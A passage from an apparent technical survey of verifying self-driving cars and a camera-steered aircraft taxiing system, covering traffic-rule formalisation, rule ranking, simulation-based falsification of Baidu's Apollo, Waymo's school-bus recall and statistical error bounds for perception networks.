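Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross and to wait for a safe gap. The automaton that models this rule has four states: away from the junction, at the junction, checking for a gap, and on the junction. The car may start checking for a gap only if no collision threatens and no pedestrian is ahead. It may enter the junction only if there is also a safe gap. If any condition fails, the car goes back to the "at the junction" state. A clock makes the check take a realistic amount of time, because the automaton would otherwise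 change state instantly.

The model checker Uppaal can run several automata side by side and search their combined states for contradictions. Alves and Schwammberger give an example of two rules that conflict. Most traffic codes require cars to stop at a red light, but many also have a green arrow that allows a right turn on red if there is enough space (or a left turn where people drive on the left).

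A search for a run that obeys both rules would not reveal this contradiction, because the green arrow permits the turn but does not require it, so a car that waits at the red light obeys both. The model therefore has to record what each rule permits and forbids, and the search has to look for a state in which the same turn is both permitted and forbidden, such as a red light with a green arrow and a clear junction. The obvious repair is to make the green arrow an exception to the red-light rule.

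By 2022, Alves and Schwammberger had drawn automata for rules 170 and 171 but had not yet combined them or searched them for conflicts. They planned to start with an existing Uppaal model of cars turning at junctions, which did not yet follow the traffic rules precisely, and to add models of the car's decision-making and surroundings. *Brake or Drive* (Rakow and Schwammberger, 2023) still listed finding and prioritising conflicting rules among the tasks for a Digital Highway Code. A 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues also describes the Code as a proposed framework.

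### Checking rules against the motion of cars

Becker (2024), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, searched for conflicts using a different notation. A Traffic Sequence Chart is a series of drawings of cars and lanes with a precise mathematical meaning. Each rule has a trigger and a consequence that must be true once the trigger has occurred.

As with the care robot's rules, a run that triggers none of the rules satisfies them all, so Becker requires the triggers to occur. The triggers must also overlap in time, because otherwise a run could satisfy one rule after another without the rules applying at the same time. A set of rules is inconsistent if the rules can be active at the same time but no run satisfies them all when they are.

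This definition is easy to satisfy. Two rules that clash in almost every situation still count as consistent if a car can obey both in at least one situation. The solver also chooses the movements of all the cars, so it can make the other drivers as cooperative as necessary.

The runs have to be physically possible. In Becker's model, a car's steering limits how sharply it can turn, and its sideways acceleration may not exceed 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s². At 30 m/s, the car therefore cannot follow a bend with a radius under about 230 m.

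Exact calculations with these equations would take too long, so the tool asks a satisfiability solver two simpler questions:

1. Can the rules be active together? The solver looks for smooth paths, made of curved segments lasting 3 s each, that respect the limits on steering and acceleration. If it finds them, a real car could get into this situation.
2. Can the car then satisfy all the rules? Here the tool checks positions only at separate moments and leaves out most limits on motion. If there is no solution even under these looser conditions, there is none for a real car.

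The tool reports a conflict only if the answers are yes and no, so every conflict it reports exists in the exact model too. The price is that it can miss conflicts that arise only from the limits of the brakes or steering, because the second question mostly ignores them. (For a single rule, it asks only the second question.)

Other researchers had formalised nine motorway rules to look for violations in recorded traffic, and Becker applied the tool to these rules. With nine rules there are up to 2,304 cases, but the tool inferred most of the answers and passed only 467 cases to the solver. The analysis took 80 seconds on a laptop.

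The tool found three rules that were inconsistent in pairs. One of them, as formalised, forbade driving in any lane but the right one, which conflicted with the two rules about changing lanes. The other two clashed because of how Becker had translated the ban on overtaking on the right. Becker made overtaking on the right the trigger and being on an acceleration lane, where it is allowed, the consequence. This is logically correct, but in this method a trigger should be something a car may normally do. Both findings concern the translation more than the law. In a second test, with charts by a student who was not an expert in formal specification, the tool was also best at finding translation errors, such as impossible sequences of events.

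### Ranking the rules

If a conflict is real, the car needs a way to choose which rule to break. The simplest method is a fixed ranking of all the rules. Alves and Schwammberger doubt that a single ranking can work everywhere and want priorities to depend on the situation.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule assigns a run a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above it, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A rulebook ranks some rules above others but may leave some pairs unranked. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y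 does.

Suppose an obstacle blocks a car's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from the next one, which is empty. Using one of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car can choose between four paths, listed from shortest to longest:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No |
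| C: cross the line | No | No | Yes |
| D: cross the line on a longer path | No | No | Yes |

The rulebook ranks "do not stay blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest. "Keep clear of obstacles" and "do not cross the line" are in between, and neither outranks the other. B and C are both better than A because they get past the obstacle, which outranks not crossing the line. C is also better than D because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank B against C, so the car may take either.

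A designer who wants a definite answer has to rank the two middle rules. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks higher, and stays in its lane and passes with less clearance if the line ranks higher. Censi and colleagues obtained both results when they planned paths around a stationary vehicle. A rule against collisions would rank above all of these, so the car would not cross into oncoming traffic.

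The rulebook's ranking does not depend on why the lane is blocked. If the obstacle is a car waiting to turn left, the German courts forbid crossing the line, but a car programmed to rank clearance above the line would cross it anyway. Manas and colleagues instead attach exceptions to each rule. In their example, a car may cross a solid line with caution to get past a stalled vehicle. With either method, the software has to distinguish a stalled car from one that is about to turn.

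When every rule has its own rank, a planner can compare the available paths by how much each violates the most important rule, use the next rule to break ties, and so on. This is called minimum-violation planning. Unlike the surgical robot's safety filter, which may find no permitted command, the planner always returns a path, even if every path is bad. However, the smallest improvement on one rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Suppose the required clearance is 1 m, and one path leaves 0.95 m while another leaves the full 1 m but crosses a solid line. A planner that ranks clearance first will cross the line to gain 5 cm. Designers can avoid this by giving both rules the same rank and adding up their weighted scores, but then they have to choose the weights.

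### Who decides which law to break

The objection to ranking traffic laws is that neither a company nor its software should decide which laws to break. A manufacturer that lets its cars cross a solid line to get around a blocked lane makes that decision in advance for every car it sells, whereas a human driver makes it on the spot and may have to justify it in court.

One answer is that some situations leave no good choice. In a simulation by Censi and colleagues, a car is driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. Braking at no more than 3.5 m/s², the car needs 12.9 m to stop, so it cannot avoid a collision. If it ranks all collisions as equally bad, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down before it hits the other vehicle. If it ranks collisions for which it would be at fault as worse, it stays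 in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than if it had swerved. A car with no ranking would still do something. But this answer covers only emergencies, and a car behind a stalled lorry, for example, can usually obey the law by waiting.

Another answer is that the law already excuses some violations. Manas and colleagues mention the doctrine of necessity, under which a driver may break a rule to prevent greater harm. If engineers write such exceptions into the rules, the car does not break the law when it uses them. But courts decide afterwards, case by case, what counts as necessary, and engineers may guess wrong, for example by assuming that identifying an offender justifies crossing a line on the road.

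Censi and colleagues largely accept the objection. They argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate, and that manufacturers could settle the remaining details. This seems feasible. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. Twelve groups form only 66 pairs, compared with 19,900 for 200 individual rules.

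Until legislators rank conflicting traffic laws, courts will have to judge the rankings that manufacturers choose. Manas and colleagues suggest that cars record each violation together with the higher-ranked rule that justified it. They also think the industry may push for a "reasonable AV standard", which would give autonomous vehicles some flexibility in how they follow the law.

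## Searching simulations for traffic violations

Writing every traffic law as a formula and ranking them doesn't show whether a car's software obeys them. A complete driving program, with neural networks that recognise objects and extensive route-planning code, is too big to prove anything about. Falsification can still test it, using a simulator as the model. An optimiser changes the scene (other vehicles, pedestrians, weather) until a run breaks a law. Exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous, as Ničković points out in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026).

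### Measuring how close a run came

Random scenes seldom produce rare violations, as the aircraft simulations showed. An optimiser can do better if it has a score that shows whether a change to the scene brought the car closer to a violation, even when the run was still legal. Engineers use a robustness value for this. It is positive if the run satisfies the constraint and negative if it breaks it, and its magnitude shows by how much.

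For the rule "speed always below 100 km/h", a run's robustness value is 100 minus its peak speed in km/h. A run that peaks at 93 km/h scores 7, and one that peaks at 104 km/h scores −4. If two scenes lead to peaks of 93 and 97 km/h, neither breaks the limit, but the optimiser continues from the second because it came closer to breaking it.

The score for "eventually" is the largest value instead of the smallest, because the condition only has to hold once. Suppose a car must slow to below 0.5 km/h within three seconds of a red light, and its speed after each second is 12, 6 and 2 km/h. Subtracting each speed from 0.5 gives −11.5, −5.5 and −1.5. The score is the largest of these, −1.5, so the car missed the requirement by 1.5 km/h.

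Two constraints joined by "and" get the smaller of their two scores, and two joined by "or" get the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". Suppose the rule is "if rain is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, stay below 30 km/h", and a car's speed peaks at 45 km/h in rain of 0.4. "Not A" scores 0.1 and B scores −15, so the run scores 0.1 and is legal. In rain of 0.1 it would have scored 0.4. The score falls as the rain gets heavier, which leads the optimiser towards heavier rain. At 0.6 the score becomes −0.1 and the car breaks the rule.

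The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The car is 15 km/h too fast, but the violation scores only −0.1 because the larger number came from the rain scale. Such scores don't mean much until somebody scales the quantities. Yes-or-no conditions cause more trouble, because a green light is no closer to red in one run than in another.

### Turning 24 Chinese laws into targets

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used this method on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They expressed 57 of the 60 rules they examined in China's road traffic regulations in a language based on signal temporal logic. One of the other three requires drivers to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24 rules, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows. They could not test any of the 12 highway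 rules.

The language describes the road from the driver's position, with conditions such as "the light ahead is yellow" or "a pedestrian with priority is ahead". The same formula therefore works on any map. In an earlier language, the user had to name each traffic light and write a new specification for every scene.

As with the UK stop sign, turning the law into formulas changes it in places. Article 38, as Sun and colleagues translate it, permits cars to go when the light is green, but the formula requires a car at the line to start moving within two time steps if nobody with priority is in the way.

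A law can also be broken in several ways. At a yellow light, a car that has reached the stop line may fail to drive on, and a car further back may fail to stop. An optimiser with a single score would keep returning to whichever violation is easier to provoke, so LawBreaker splits each formula into separate violations. For example, "always (if a or b, then c)" fails if at some moment a is true and c is not, or if b is true and c is not. The 24 laws give 82 violations. Because LawBreaker scores the violation instead of the law, the signs are reversed and the search tries to raise the score. With a limit of 80 km/h, a car that reaches 85 scores 5.

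The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate 20 random scenes and let Apollo drive through each.
2. Score every run against every violation not yet found, and cross off those that occurred.
3. For each remaining violation, keep the scene that came closest.
4. Create 20 new scenes from the best ones by mixing their features and making small random changes, for example to positions, speeds, weather and the time of day.
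5. Repeat for 20 generations, which gives 420 drives with the first batch.

Engineers call this kind of search fuzzing. Because it selects and recombines the best candidates, it is also a genetic algorithm.

### How Apollo broke the law

Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 laws, and the older version 5.0 broke 12 of those. Those 14 laws include the rules on green, yellow and red lights, changing lanes, overtaking, signalling, and driving slowly in bad weather. The search found no violations of the general speed limits or of the rules on priority at junctions without lights.

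Sun and colleagues compared the two versions in three settings: a T-junction with traffic lights, a road with stationary and slow vehicles to overtake, and a crossroads with lights and traffic in both directions. Across the experiments, Apollo sometimes rushed a yellow light and crashed. At other times it had already reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated and crossed on red. While overtaking, it misjudged its distance to a turning bus and hit the bus. Some violations caused only inefficiency, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle after the light had turned green.

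Each version drove 5,040 times in these settings. The search produced 77 scenes with accidents for version 5.0 and 96 for version 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to the newer version's more aggressive deep-learning model. These counts are not accident rates, because the search deliberately looks for violations. LawBreaker also links an accident to a law whenever the accident and a violation of that law occur in the same run, so the violation may not have caused the accident.

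The scores helped only modestly. On average, a guided run found between 16.25 and 25 of the 82 violations, depending on the setting and version, while the same number of random scenes found between 14.75 and 23.75. The advantage of guided runs ranged from 0.75 to 4.75 violations.

Apollo's perception software was still under development, so the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of other road users. The experiment therefore tested how Apollo plans and drives, but not whether it recognises what is on the road. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested recognition with a successor called TrashFuzz, which moves roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees. Apollo broke 15 of the same 24 laws. In most cases it hesitated or failed to proceed, but in one case an arrangement of bins overloaded the perception software, and Apollo mistook a red light for green.

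LawBreaker can place obstacles anywhere. Sun and colleagues give the example of a meteorite on a pedestrian crossing, but a crash with a meteorite is little evidence of how a vehicle handles ordinary driving. TrashFuzz also addresses this problem by accepting only layouts that follow official guidelines for public streets, so a bin may stand on the pavement but not in the middle of the road.

Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 date from 2019 and 2020, so LawBreaker's numbers do not describe the cars of 2026.

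### Simulated failures on a test track

A violation found in simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked this with a real car, a Lincoln running the Apollo 3.5 driving software, at a test site in Concord, California. They built a detailed digital copy of the site and simulated a single situation, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates, and walks on.

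Three quantities varied at random across the simulations: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 s), how far she walks before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long she hesitates (1 to 3 s). The constraint was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 m apart, so the robustness value is the smallest distance between them minus 2.5 m. Two per cent of the 1,294 simulations broke the constraint.

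Fremont and colleagues then chose seven scenes to test on the track. They called a scene "marginal" if it was safe in simulation but close to unsafe ones. A dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian, and setting up took eight people half a day.

| Scene in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Track runs that broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
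| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 track runs of scenes that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other scenes, 14 were safe. The simulator helped to predict danger, but 23 runs of seven scenes is a small sample. The constraint is also crude, because it measures distance from the car's centre and a car is longer than it is wide. A dummy 2.4 m from the centre counts as a violation even if it is beside the car and more than a metre clear of it.

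Part of the mismatch came from the equipment. The platform could not start automatically, so somebody watched a countdown and started it by hand. GPS errors put the car slightly out of position. The simulated sensors produced less detailed data than the real ones, and Apollo ran on different computers.

To remove some of these causes, Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's actual movements on the track and used them to simulate each run again five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the real road runs slightly uphill. The five simulations of each run also differed from one another despite having the same setup, so either Apollo or its connection to the simulator does not always behave the same way.

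A guarantee proved for a simulation would carry over to the real car if the two never differed by more than a small, known amount. For the four track runs with accurate position records, the worst deviation from the simulations averaged between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. The highest robustness value of the seven simulated scenes was 3.45 m, too small a margin to allow for such a deviation. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator could not yet support guarantees about the real car.

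They also replayed Apollo's records to find out why it had failed. In the run that ended in the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between giving way and going first, and in the remaining one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. LawBreaker could not have found the failure that caused the collision, because it gave Apollo the true positions.

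### What to conclude from a search that finds nothing

Apollo obeyed ten of the 24 laws in every run LawBreaker tried, but it might still break one of them in another scene. If n scenes drawn independently at random produce no violations, one can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a violation is below about 3/n. With 1,294 such scenes, the limit would be about 0.23 per cent.

This calculation depends on how one draws the scenes. Fremont and colleagues' 2 per cent is a fair estimate if pedestrians are as likely to wait 7 s as 15 s, but nobody has shown that real pedestrians behave like that. The calculation also does not apply directly to scenes chosen by an optimiser, because they are not independent random draws.

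Another approach is to measure how much of the problem a search has covered. LawBreaker counts how many of the 82 violations it found, and no guided run found more than 27. The count does not distinguish which of the other 55 are impossible in that setting and which the search missed. Sun and colleagues cite work by Hauer and Schmidt that treats coverage as a coupon collector's problem. If there were 82 equally common kinds of scene, it would take about 409 random draws on average to see every kind at least once. Rare kinds take much longer, and the calculation leaves out any kinds that nobody has listed.

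A list of failures is also less useful than a description of the context in which they occur. According to Ničković, engineers describe scenarios at four levels: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. Falsification returns concrete scenes, in which every value is fixed. By contrast, the safe region for an aircraft advisory is a condition that separates safe states from possibly unsafe ones, including states that nobody has simulated.

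Clustering can help show which conditions unsafe simulations share. Fremont and colleagues plotted their simulations by waiting time and walking distance, and most of the unsafe ones fell into a group with shorter waits and shorter walks. But a second group had long waits, and the researchers found no simple rule that separated safe from unsafe scenes. They could plot the results because they varied only three quantities. With dozens, an engineer needs software to find groups, and scenes that fall between two failures may still be safe.

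Proofs can also help choose which scenes to simulate. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes simulating scenes at the edge of a proof's assumptions, where a small error in the model matters most, and situations in which two separately proved rules call for different actions. A simulation can check all the rules together, whereas proofs usually deal with one property at a time. Schwammberger and colleagues see the accuracy of the simulator as the main difficulty and want physical tests to check it. Their paper sets out a plan and reports no experiments.

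### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi passed such a bus. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

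Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025). Its software had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. When the car was stopped for a bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

The two constraints, "stay stopped for the bus" and "do not hold up the bus", do not conflict here, because a bus that is letting children on or off is not trying to leave. The software made a wrong prediction and then prioritised the wrong constraint. Waymo's repair gives staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

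The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A search of the previous version might have found nothing wrong, so engineers would have to repeat the search for every release.

A search for school-bus violations would need a rule about stopped school buses and a scene that contains one. LawBreaker's language includes buses but not stop arms or flashing bus lights, so somebody would first have to add them. Even then, the robustness value, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule, would give the search little guidance. For the rule "speed below 0.5 km/h while the lights are flashing", every run in which the car stays stopped scores exactly 0.5, even if the software was about to drive on.

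Ordinary test driving would be a slow way to find the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to it between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, although some violations probably went unrecorded.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions related to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote on 20 November that five incidents had occurred that month after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the final version. But violations continued after the recall, and the district had documented 23 by late January, Blad reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

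One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). To reproduce this violation, a simulator would need to model the remote assistants as well as the car and the street.

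Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo says it is safer around school buses than human drivers are, which may be true, but the law requires every driver to stop every time.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a repair had worked. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

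## An aircraft that steers by camera

LawBreaker bypassed Apollo's perception software, but a vehicle that steers by camera depends on perception. Boeing built an experimental system that steers aircraft on the ground by camera. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line of the runway or taxiway and the angle between its heading and that line. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

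The controller and the aircraft's motion can be modelled like those of a car, but the camera cannot. Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway would require showing that the estimates are good enough for every picture the camera could take from each position. A picture consists of 216,000 numbers (360 by 200 pixels in three colours), and the same position looks different at noon, in rain or with skid marks on the ground. Nobody can write a formula that includes all these pictures and no others. The model for TaxiNet therefore lacks its most important part, the link between the aircraft's position and the picture. The collision-avoidance networks had only five inputs with known ranges, which a tool could search completely.

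Some researchers fill this gap with a geometric model of the camera and the scene, or with a second neural network that generates runway pictures. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods. A proof that relies on such a model or network covers only the pictures it can produce, and much of the research on TaxiNet has therefore used other methods.

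### Failures in the early morning and at a runway crossing

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the flight simulator X-Plane to generate the images. They described the possible scenes in Scenic, a programming language that lets users make values random. The VerifAI toolkit then selected scenes, ran them and gave each run a robustness value.

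The scenes covered the hours from 6 am to 6 pm, six kinds of cloud and various amounts of rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centre line, pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. It had to come within 1.5 m of the line in 10 s and stay there until the run ended at 30 s. It did so in 55.2 per cent of over 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

The researchers in Berkeley did not know which pictures Boeing had used for training, so they had to infer the causes of TaxiNet's failures from the results. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also steered the aircraft off the runway when a run started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, which interrupts the painted lines.

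The afternoon failures were harder to explain, because they occurred in bright, clear weather and became rarer under cloud. Shortly after noon, the aircraft's own shadow enters the camera's view and then moves across it. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the constraint, so the network had caused all the failures.

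They retrained the network on new pictures from the same Scenic program, keeping the number of pictures the same:

| Training pictures | Runs that met the constraint | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on random or evenly spread scenes fixed the problems with the time of day and the clouds, but not the one at the crossing. The network in the last row rarely left the runway there, but it still strayed by several metres and did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Adding pictures of a known failure can also make a network worse. When Fremont and colleagues added 20 per cent more pictures, all of the crossing, to the random set and continued training, the success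 rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Adding the same number of ordinary pictures instead raised it to 85 per cent.

As in the pedestrian simulations, these percentages depend on the mix of scenes and are not guarantees. In this mix, 6 am was as common as noon. A failure rate of 14 per cent would also be far too high for a real aircraft, although Boeing never intended this prototype for service.

### Which mistakes are harmless

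Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the camera and the network out of their analysis. They let the estimate take any value and calculate which estimates keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

The smallest model divides the taxiway into three strips. The centre strip extends 2.7 m to either side of the line, and the left and right strips extend from there to the edges, 8 m from the line. The aircraft points straight ahead, left or right. A heading more than 35 degrees from the line counts as a violation, because the aircraft would be difficult to manoeuvre at that angle.

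At each step, the controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right. If the aircraft points straight and turns right, it moves one strip to the right and ends up pointing right. If it then goes straight, it moves another strip to the right. If it turns left instead, it stays in its strip and points straight again. A second right turn would take it past the heading limit.

The controller chooses its command from the estimate:

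| Command | Estimates that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | Centre, straight; left strip, pointing right; right strip, pointing left |
| Turn right | Left strip, straight; left strip, pointing left; centre, pointing left |
| Turn left | Right strip, straight; right strip, pointing right; centre, pointing right |

Suppose the aircraft is in the right strip and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would break the heading limit, so it has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates lead to a left turn. One is correct, and the other two, "right strip, straight" and "centre, pointing right", are wrong but harmless.

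An aircraft that starts in the centre and points straight can reach seven states:

| True state | Safe commands | Safe estimates out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight, right | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left strip, straight | Straight, right | 6 |
| Right strip, straight | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left strip, pointing left | Right | 3 |
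| Right strip, pointing right | Left | 3 |

Of the 63 combinations of true state and estimate, 39 are safe, although the estimate is correct in only seven. If the network always gives a safe estimate, the aircraft never violates either constraint, however long it taxis, because every safe command leads to a state that also has a safe command. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because every unsafe estimate causes a violation in the same step.

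This guarantee involves no probability and applies in any weather. But someone still has to show that the network meets the condition, which is again a claim about every picture from a given position. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training the network on the condition, so that any safe estimate would count as correct. This would give training more freedom than requiring the exact position, but they have not tried it yet.

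The analysis includes a monitor that checks the estimates while the aircraft is moving. The monitor has no access to the true position, but in the model it can work it out, because the start is known and each command has exactly one result. If the first estimate is "left strip, straight", the controller turns right, so the aircraft must now be in the right strip and pointing right. The monitor then accepts only the three estimates that lead to a left turn. On a real taxiway, a gust or a slippery patch could move the aircraft differently, and the monitor's calculation would be wrong.

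PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, confirmed that the model with the monitor never violates the constraints. However, the probability that the monitor rejects an estimate tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The method can also handle finer models. With 101 strips instead of three, the system without the network has 92,709 states, but the monitor has only 301, and the calculation took 82 s.

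### Counting the network's mistakes

The condition on the estimates treats every mistake as possible, however unlikely. To find out how likely a violation is, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They counted the mistakes in 11,108 pictures with known positions, this time with five strips. The network chose the correct strip in 62 per cent of pictures and the correct heading in 70 per cent. When the aircraft was pointing straight, the network estimated "straight" in 67.5 per cent of cases, "left" in 30.4 per cent and "right" in 2.1 per cent.

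Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. According to these frequencies, there is a 27 per cent chance that a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft one strip to the right and pointing right. From there, the chance that the next estimate leads to another right turn, past the heading limit, is 3.7 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 1 per cent that both mistakes happen in the first two decisions. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and does this for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

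The frequencies come from a limited number of pictures, so the true probabilities may differ. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals at levels from 95 to 99 per cent. They managed this for only four steps within a two-hour time limit. The calculations also left out any mistake that never occurred in the data, even though it might occur on a taxiway.

The model also wrongly assumes that each mistake is independent of the previous one. A shadow that causes one wrong estimate will still be there in the next picture, so the same mistake may recur many times in a row. This could be much more dangerous than the model predicts.

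To reduce mistakes, the team added a check for signs inside the network that an estimate is unreliable. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another one, and it aborts after several failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the pictures passed, and the heading was right in 76 per cent of these, compared with 70 per cent without the check. The calculated probability of a violation fell.

### Error bounds from conformal prediction

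Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose somebody records the network's largest error in each of 99 runs and sorts these errors by size. If these runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities, the next run's largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a probability of at least 95 per cent of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The method needs no other assumption about how the errors are distributed. Errors within a run may depend on one another, because each run contributes a single number.

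A single bound for the whole run is often too cautious, because the largest errors may occur in only a few places, such as a runway crossing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each, using the largest error of each run within that region. The regions share the permitted probability of failure. With five regions and 1 per cent for each, the probability that any of the bounds fails is at most 5 per cent. An optimiser chooses the borders between the regions and can also choose each region's share.

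A tool then computes the reachable sets, which contain every state the system can reach if the errors stay within these bounds. The system stays inside these sets for the whole run with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A run that leaves them does not necessarily end in a violation, but the proof no longer covers it.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars rather than on TaxiNet. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a network estimates its position from images. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an older method whose bounds depend on time. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the older method. In 2,000 further runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2 per cent of the time. With only two regions,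 the sets were much larger than the older method's.

The other car was a small racing car with a laser scanner. For this car, the new method's sets were only slightly smaller (2.46 m² compared with 2.47 m²), and the proved distance from the wall rose from 20 to 21 cm.

A guarantee that may fail in one run out of 20 is far too weak for an aircraft, but stricter guarantees need more data. To limit the probability of failure to one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 recorded runs, even with a single region.

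### Conditions that nobody sampled

Statistical bounds hold only for conditions like those in the data, an assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues state in their analysis, so more runs would not help if they all took place in good weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A data set with equal numbers of both would give an accuracy of about 73 per cent, which is too low for bright conditions and much too high for dark ones.

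The Mountain Car experiment does not answer this objection. Its network was trained on sharp pictures and still worked with blurred ones in the test, but the bounds were calculated from runs with blurred pictures too. If the blur had appeared only after that calculation, the 95 per cent guarantee would not have applied.

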